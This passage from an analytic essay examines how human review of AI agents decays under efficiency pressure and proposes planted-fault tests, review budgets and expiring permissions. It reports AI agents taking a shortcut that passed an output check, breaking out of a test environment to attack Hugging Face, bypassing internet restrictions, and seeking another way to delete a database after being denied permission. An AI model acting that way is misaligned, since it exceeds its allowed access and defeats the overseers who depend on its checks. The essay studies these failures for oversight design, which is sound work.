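More time and effort do not always improve review, because the reviewer also has to know what to look at. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well AI agents could do ordinary research tasks.

One task used videos of fruit flies moving while a small light went on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those speeds across the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted range, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the scientists examined its steps, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With another set of videos, the same method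 could have given a badly wrong answer.

A reviewer who compared the output with the expected figure a hundred times, with perfect concentration, would have approved it every time. A company that moves its reviewers from examining the work to examining the results can therefore lose safety margin even if every reviewer stays as careful as before.

Reading everything the agents did is impractical. Passi and Singh describe another study, in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read. People can ask an agent for a shorter explanation, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. This is a serious weakness for companies at the last stage of reduced review, where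 people mainly read reports.

The laboratory's lead researcher made better use of limited attention by starting with a basic check. For a task that classified leg movements, he first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines did not follow this pattern, something had already gone wrong and he had no reason to examine the rest. The check was quick, but only someone who knew how flies walk would have thought of it.

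A person checking a graph can miss some errors. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph will still look normal. Passi and Singh did not measure how the scientists' review changed over time, and the scientists were building tests for agents, not using agents under pressure to publish. The fieldwork is most useful for showing what a measure of careful review would have to include.

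Using AI may also make it harder for people to acquire the knowledge such checks depend on. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read code and find bugs, and did not make them much faster on average. Because the participants were learning something new, the experiments do not show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

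### Are AI developers normalizing deviance?

Barkett and colleagues make a broader claim about the companies that build AI systems. They argue that four mechanisms found in earlier disasters, including the loss of Challenger, are now at work in AI development:

1. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
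2. False assurance from prior success lets each release that causes no catastrophe lower the standard of evidence for the next.
3. Structural secrecy keeps safety researchers' findings from the people who decide on releases, because they work in different teams with different incentives.
4. Erosion of independent oversight leaves developers writing, carrying out and enforcing the policies that are supposed to restrain them.

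They compare the last of these to Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that had two crashes within five months in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee.

Barkett and colleagues describe conditions consistent with normalized deviance, but they caution that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts could come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often these mechanisms end in failure. They also acknowledge that AI developers know much more about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although they doubt that awareness is enough.

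They propose that researchers tell the two explanations apart by collecting successive versions of the developers' safety policies and comparing the changes with events at the time. If developers are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become stricter or more precise. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, and the language should become more permissive.

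Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the development of more capable models to safeguards, fits the second pattern well. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

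The policy became more permissive, with a condition about competition, through a single, published decision. Explicit choice explains this revision better than drift or normalization does, whether or not the choice was wise. The engineers at NASA had come to believe that damaged seals were an acceptable risk, but a rule that depends on a competitor's position does not require anyone to believe that the danger has become smaller. It may reflect a judgement that stopping alone would do little good, which people can dispute openly.

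Several months later, both companies stopped some of their work for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

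These pauses count against the simplest version of the claim, in which developers carry on after each warning. The companies paused after evidence of danger, even though pausing delayed them in a competitive market. But Cook and Rasmussen's model also predicts that people will become more cautious after a painful, well-publicised accident and then gradually less so. The pauses are therefore also consistent with drift. A better test would be whether the safeguards added during the pauses still work a year later, after a long period without incidents.

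The proposed study of policy revisions would also need careful design, because competitive events are so frequent in this industry. If rivals released an important model in two months out of every three, about eight of twelve revisions would fall in such months by chance, and there would be a 39 per cent chance of nine or more. Researchers could reduce this problem by having people who don't know the date of each revision judge whether it was stricter or more permissive, and by examining the reasons the company gave for it at the time.

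Even a clear result would cover only written policy, and practice can change even if the policy doesn't, as with the hurried greasing at Alaska Airlines. A developer could keep the same safety policy for years while more of its researchers, like Selsam, stopped looking at the code.

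## Ways to keep a safety margin under efficiency pressure

A stricter written policy would not keep those researchers reading code for long if reading it remained slow and seldom turned anything up. Rasmussen considered three ways to keep a safety margin under such pressures: widen the margin, campaign for more care, or show people where the safety boundary is and let them practise near it. He favoured the third, because he expected people to use up a wider margin and campaigns to work only while they lasted.

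### Wider margins and how people use them up

An organisation can widen its margin with better equipment or an extra safeguard. Rasmussen thought people would very likely respond by working closer to the new limit, so safety would depend on how easily they could recover after crossing it. If the improved system also gave them less warning, or less time to recover, it could be more dangerous than the old one.

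Some of his evidence came from road traffic, where Gerald Wilde, a Canadian professor, had proposed the theory of risk homeostasis. On this theory, people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches a target level that they accept. Drivers with better brakes would feel safer than they need to, and would drive faster or brake later. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, explain that the target depends on the costs and benefits of taking risks. A courier paid by the delivery would presumably accept more risk than one paid by the hour. In a published debate, Wilde, Robertson and Pless's *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, the case for the theory relies partly on countries that switched from driving on the left to the right. Drivers there were more careful until they found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared, and accidents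 fell only temporarily.

In the best-known study of anti-lock brakes, experimenters in Munich randomly gave taxi drivers cars with or without them. The two groups had different types of crash but about the same number overall. Drivers with anti-lock brakes may have taken more risks, as Wilde's theory predicts. But a British survey by TRL, a transport research laboratory, suggests that some drivers did not know how to use the brakes. Women with anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women without them, but this difference disappeared among the women who knew most about the brakes.

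O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, rejected Wilde's claim that road safety research had validated the theory of risk homeostasis. But a literature review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety centre, concluded that researchers had demonstrated adaptation to several safety measures, both in individual behaviour and in accident figures. In a French trial, men who wore bicycle helmets rode 2.4 kilometres an hour faster, while women rode no faster. The researchers thought the extra speed was unlikely to cancel the helmets' protection.

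A safety improvement still makes people safer if they offset only part of it by taking more risk. If new brakes halve the risk of a crash at any given speed, and drivers then speed up enough to raise that risk by 30 per cent, the risk is 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, or 65 per cent of its original level. Drivers would have to speed up enough to double the risk to cancel the benefit. Rasmussen's warning is therefore a reason to measure what people do after an improvement, but not to give up on improvements. A company that adds automatic tests to human review should check a few months later whether its reviewers have begun to read less.

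### Campaigns and visible boundaries

A safety campaign counteracts efficiency pressures without removing them, so it has to continue for as long as they do. If a manager asks reviewers to slow down in March, they may well do so that month. But if just as many changes are waiting in June, they will have the same reasons to hurry as before. Rasmussen credited such campaigns with much of industry's existing safety, but thought further improvement would require changing the conditions that shape behaviour in a particular workplace.

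He called making boundaries visible the most promising general approach, and thought it might also make work more efficient. People who work close to a boundary they know may be safer than people who have to keep a very large margin, because pressure will reduce that margin unpredictably. Reviewers who know which 30 of a month's 1,000 program changes could delete customer records can read those 30 slowly and the rest quickly. They could also use a copy of the system to practise stopping an AI agent before it runs a destructive command. If they failed, they would learn how little time they had, and nobody would lose any data.

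Making the boundary visible carries a risk. People who think they know exactly where it is may work right up to it, so a wrong estimate could be more dangerous than having no estimate.

His remark about the measuring channel implies that a manager who wants to keep work within a boundary needs information about the actual state of the work, in a form she can compare with her goal. If her goal is to let no more than one serious fault escape every 33 months, she can't tell from a weekly count of approved changes whether she is meeting it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* draws on Leveson's work to list four conditions for control: a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of how it works. A manager may have a clear goal and full authority but no way to observe how carefully people review. A reviewer who hasn't read the code for a year may see every change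 but no longer have a good enough model of the program to judge them.

### Learning before the accident

How an organisation can learn about its margin depends on how often things go wrong. Rasmussen sorted hazards into three classes and described the strategy that had developed for each. The last column applies his scheme to AI outputs.

| Accidents | Rasmussen's examples | How people control the risk | Possible counterpart in AI review |
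|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | Injuries at work | Count past accidents and remove common causes | Minor bugs in a web page |
| Infrequent and medium-sized | Hotel fires, train collisions | Analyse the latest major accident and strengthen the defences | A fault that stops customers paying for a day |
| Very rare and unacceptable | Nuclear meltdowns | Predict how an accident could happen, build independent defences, and check each one in operation | Permanent loss of a hospital's patient records |

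Rasmussen expected a company to need several safety strategies at once, because every workplace has several kinds of hazard. A software team can safely learn about minor bugs by counting them. Waiting for a major accident is a poor way to learn about rare and irreversible faults, partly because somebody has to suffer the accident first, and partly because the AI system may have changed by the time the team understands what happened.

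The remaining method is predictive analysis. Its main advantage is that people can measure each defence much sooner than they could measure the accidents it prevents. In the earlier example with three safeguards, 0.03 serious faults escaped each month, so the company could expect to wait nearly 28 years to see ten escapes. It could estimate the catch rates of its reviewers, tests and staged release within a few months by giving each of them 100 known faults. Rasmussen also wanted the assumptions behind an accepted risk written down, because they become the conditions that staff must maintain. If the company accepted the risk assuming that reviewers catch 80 per cent of serious faults, a fall to 60 per cent would break that condition, even if nothing had gone wrong.

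AI review fits this class imperfectly. Predictive analysis was developed for power stations and chemical plants, where the main hazards are known and the equipment restricts how an accident can unfold. Rasmussen considered extending it to less structured work an unsolved research problem. An AI agent may cause harm in a way nobody listed, and several defences may miss the same fault. A company should therefore check each defence in operation, but treat the combined probability as a rough and probably optimistic estimate.

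### Planting faults to measure the catch rate

Airports have checked their baggage screeners in this way for many years. Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the software added one. If it did, she examines the bag again with the added image removed.

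Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items on average, and those who did better on the artificial images also did better in the covert tests. A screener one standard deviation above average on the images would find roughly 85 per cent.

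The artificial images still overstated how well screeners detect real items. Screeners caught a larger share of the images, probably because some look unrealistic and are easy to spot. The average score also rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent, because a test that almost everyone passes cannot distinguish careful screeners from careless ones.

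A reliable score for one person also takes many tests. When the images were hard enough, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and this took 214 tests on average. The airport added an image to 2.9 per cent of bags. If faults were planted in code changes at that rate, a programmer who reviews 100 changes a month would see about three, and would need almost three years to see 100. A team of 30 such reviewers would see 87 a month. If the team's catch rate fell from 80 to 60 per cent, it would miss about 35 a month instead of 17, and a manager could notice this within a month or two.

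Besides measuring the catch rate, planted faults may keep reviewers alert by giving them more to find. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the target prevalence effect. If an AI system makes 5 serious faults in 1,000 changes and the company plants another 29, reviewers will encounter nearly seven times as many. A reviewer who skims will also soon see that she has missed some. This counters the effort gradient, but only while the company keeps planting faults.

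Reading 29 planted faults at six minutes each takes reviewers only about three hours for every 1,000 changes. Writing realistic faults probably takes much longer, and the company must block these changes automatically so that the faults don't reach customers. Reviewers may also start to treat the exercise as a game. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see artificial threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the software added nothing to it, and advise airports to keep the covert tests.

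### Review time, early signs and cuts that expire

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that organisations set a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions, so that reviewers have time to judge for themselves. A minimum time for each item weakens the effort gradient because a reviewer who has to spend six minutes on a change gains nothing by skimming it in one, though she can still leave it open while she does something else.

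Airport experience also suggests limiting the length of review sessions. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, reports that people searching for rare targets often get worse within 30 minutes. In one study of airport screeners, detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed positions about every 20 minutes. Software reviewers often work for much longer without a break, although reading code may tire people at a different rate.

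A review budget sets a minimum time for reviewing each change. If the number of changes triples and the reviewers have no more hours, their manager must hire more people, slow down the AI system, or decide which changes will go unread. This keeps the manager from leaving the trade-off to the reviewers. There is no good evidence yet on how much a minimum time raises the share of problems that reviewers catch.

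Leading indicators are measurements that should change before an accident. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* suggests tracking the average review time, how often reviewers reject an output or refer it to someone senior, and how many planted faults they detect. Companies can collect most of these cheaply, but a fall in rejections or in the number of faults found may mean either a better AI system or less careful reviewers.

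The company can use planted faults to tell whether the AI system has improved or reviewers are missing more of its faults. Dividing the number of real faults found by the share of planted faults caught gives an estimate of how many real faults there were. In the earlier example, reviewers went from finding 4 serious faults a month to finding 1. If they still catch 80 per cent of planted faults, the AI system is probably making about 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 serious faults a month, so it has probably improved. If they catch only 20 per cent, it is probably still making about 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. This estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. The company should base it on several months of results, because reviewers find so few real faults each month.

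The company then has to compare these figures with the right standard. If it compares this quarter only with the last one, it can miss a slow decline like the one in Alaska Airlines' greasing schedule. Once a quarter, somebody could compare current review with the arrangement that the company originally approved. This takes perhaps an afternoon and shows how far the perceived boundary has moved. The original standard may be out of date, especially if the AI system has improved, but anyone who wants to replace it should have to explain why. The evidence for this measure comes from accident investigations, where such comparisons exposed changes that people had missed at the time, but no trial has shown that they prevent accidents.

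A company can also require a written decision for every cut in human review. The record would include the risk limit and evidence that justify the cut, the person responsible, and the conditions for reversing it. The decision would have an expiry date, and full review would resume if nobody renewed it by then or if the AI system changed sooner.

A cut made for a busy month can last for years because nobody gets round to reversing it. If the cut has an expiry date, somebody has to do some work to keep it. Renewal may still become another form that people sign without reading. NASA's managers signed every approval for the damaged booster seals and took reassurance from the paperwork. Renewal should therefore require new measurements, which the company should judge against the original limit. The case for expiry dates rests on reasoning, not on evidence from trials. Also, when a company lets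 a warranted cut lapse, its reviewers waste time until somebody renews it.

### Should a person approve each action?

All these measures assume that human review is worth preserving. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, disputes this where people must repeatedly approve AI agents' actions. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reported his view that these reviewers do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but, after weeks of false alarms, responds less reliably and eventually misses a real emergency.

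Amazon relies on layers of permissions. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of powers, and further rules limit what it may do for each task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the logs show that it acted on behalf of a named employee. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible.

The positions of Google, Microsoft and IBM differ, although The Next Web presents all three as agreeing with Brandwine. A Google Cloud executive described AI systems that handle routine security work while people oversee them. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of development and warned that putting a person in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". None of these statements is backed by measurements, although the experiment in which testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands gives Brandwine's argument some support.

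Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person in the process is not enough. Overseers need training, time, an assigned role, and the ability to recognise a problem and intervene. Otherwise they are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so, which creates an illusion of control. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so companies using them in the EU cannot drop it.

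The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can stop or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and redesign the system. They accept that some oversight may be beyond human ability. Brandwine objects mainly to one form of real-time oversight, and he still wants people to be accountable for what agents do. The remaining dispute is whether a person can add enough protection at the moment of action to justify the delay, which probably depends on how often that person has to decide.

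Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one in 1,000 of them is dangerous, and a person has 50 minutes a day to review them all. She can spend 15 seconds on each and will see a dangerous one about once every five days. If permission rules settle 195 of the requests and pass her the other five, including any dangerous ones, she can spend ten minutes on each. One in 25 of the requests she reviews will then be dangerous, so the target prevalence effect should also be weaker. Permissions and human approval could therefore work better together than alone. But this depends on the rules recognising dangerous requests, because she no longer sees the requests they settle.

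The replacements also face the pressures that weaken human review. The Next Web reports that employees want powerful agents with broad access, while security teams want narrow permissions. Brandwine described balancing the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind", which fairly describes Rasmussen's cost gradient. The table gives hypothetical examples of how each of Amazon's safeguards could drift and how somebody might notice.

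| Safeguard | How it could weaken | How to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban on destructive actions | Staff add an exception whenever the ban delays legitimate work | Compare the exceptions with the original ban |
| Maximum powers for each agent | Staff add powers for new jobs and never remove them | List the powers that the agent has not used for a month |
| Rules for each task | The rules become broader, and nobody has time to read them | Submit requests that the rules ought to refuse |
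| Named responsibility | One person deploys more agents than she can follow | Ask her what a particular agent did last week |

Drift is much easier to detect in permissions than in a reviewer's attention, which can fade without leaving a trace. A permission stays the same until somebody changes it, and the change leaves a record, so an auditor can compare today's list with last year's in a few minutes. Permissions can also expire, just as cuts in review can. They can still drift, as the spread of standing permission rules among Claude Code's users suggests.

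They also have to cover the right actions. Brandwine described an agent that was supposed to upgrade a database but became fixed on deleting and recreating it. Telling the agent that it lacked permission to delete the database did not help, because it looked for another way to do so. He got much better results by explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service. But an explanation works only if the agent acts on it. To prevent irreversible harm, the company needs a safeguard that holds whatever the agent decides, such as a backup the agent cannot reach.

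Named responsibility is the weakest of the four against gradual change. It gives the owner a reason to care, but not the time or information to act. An owner with three agents may read their logs every day, but an owner with sixty will probably read them only after something has gone wrong, much as the master of the Herald heard about the doors only if somebody reported a problem. Her company could limit the number of agents per person, but it would face the same pressure to raise that limit as it once faced to cut review.
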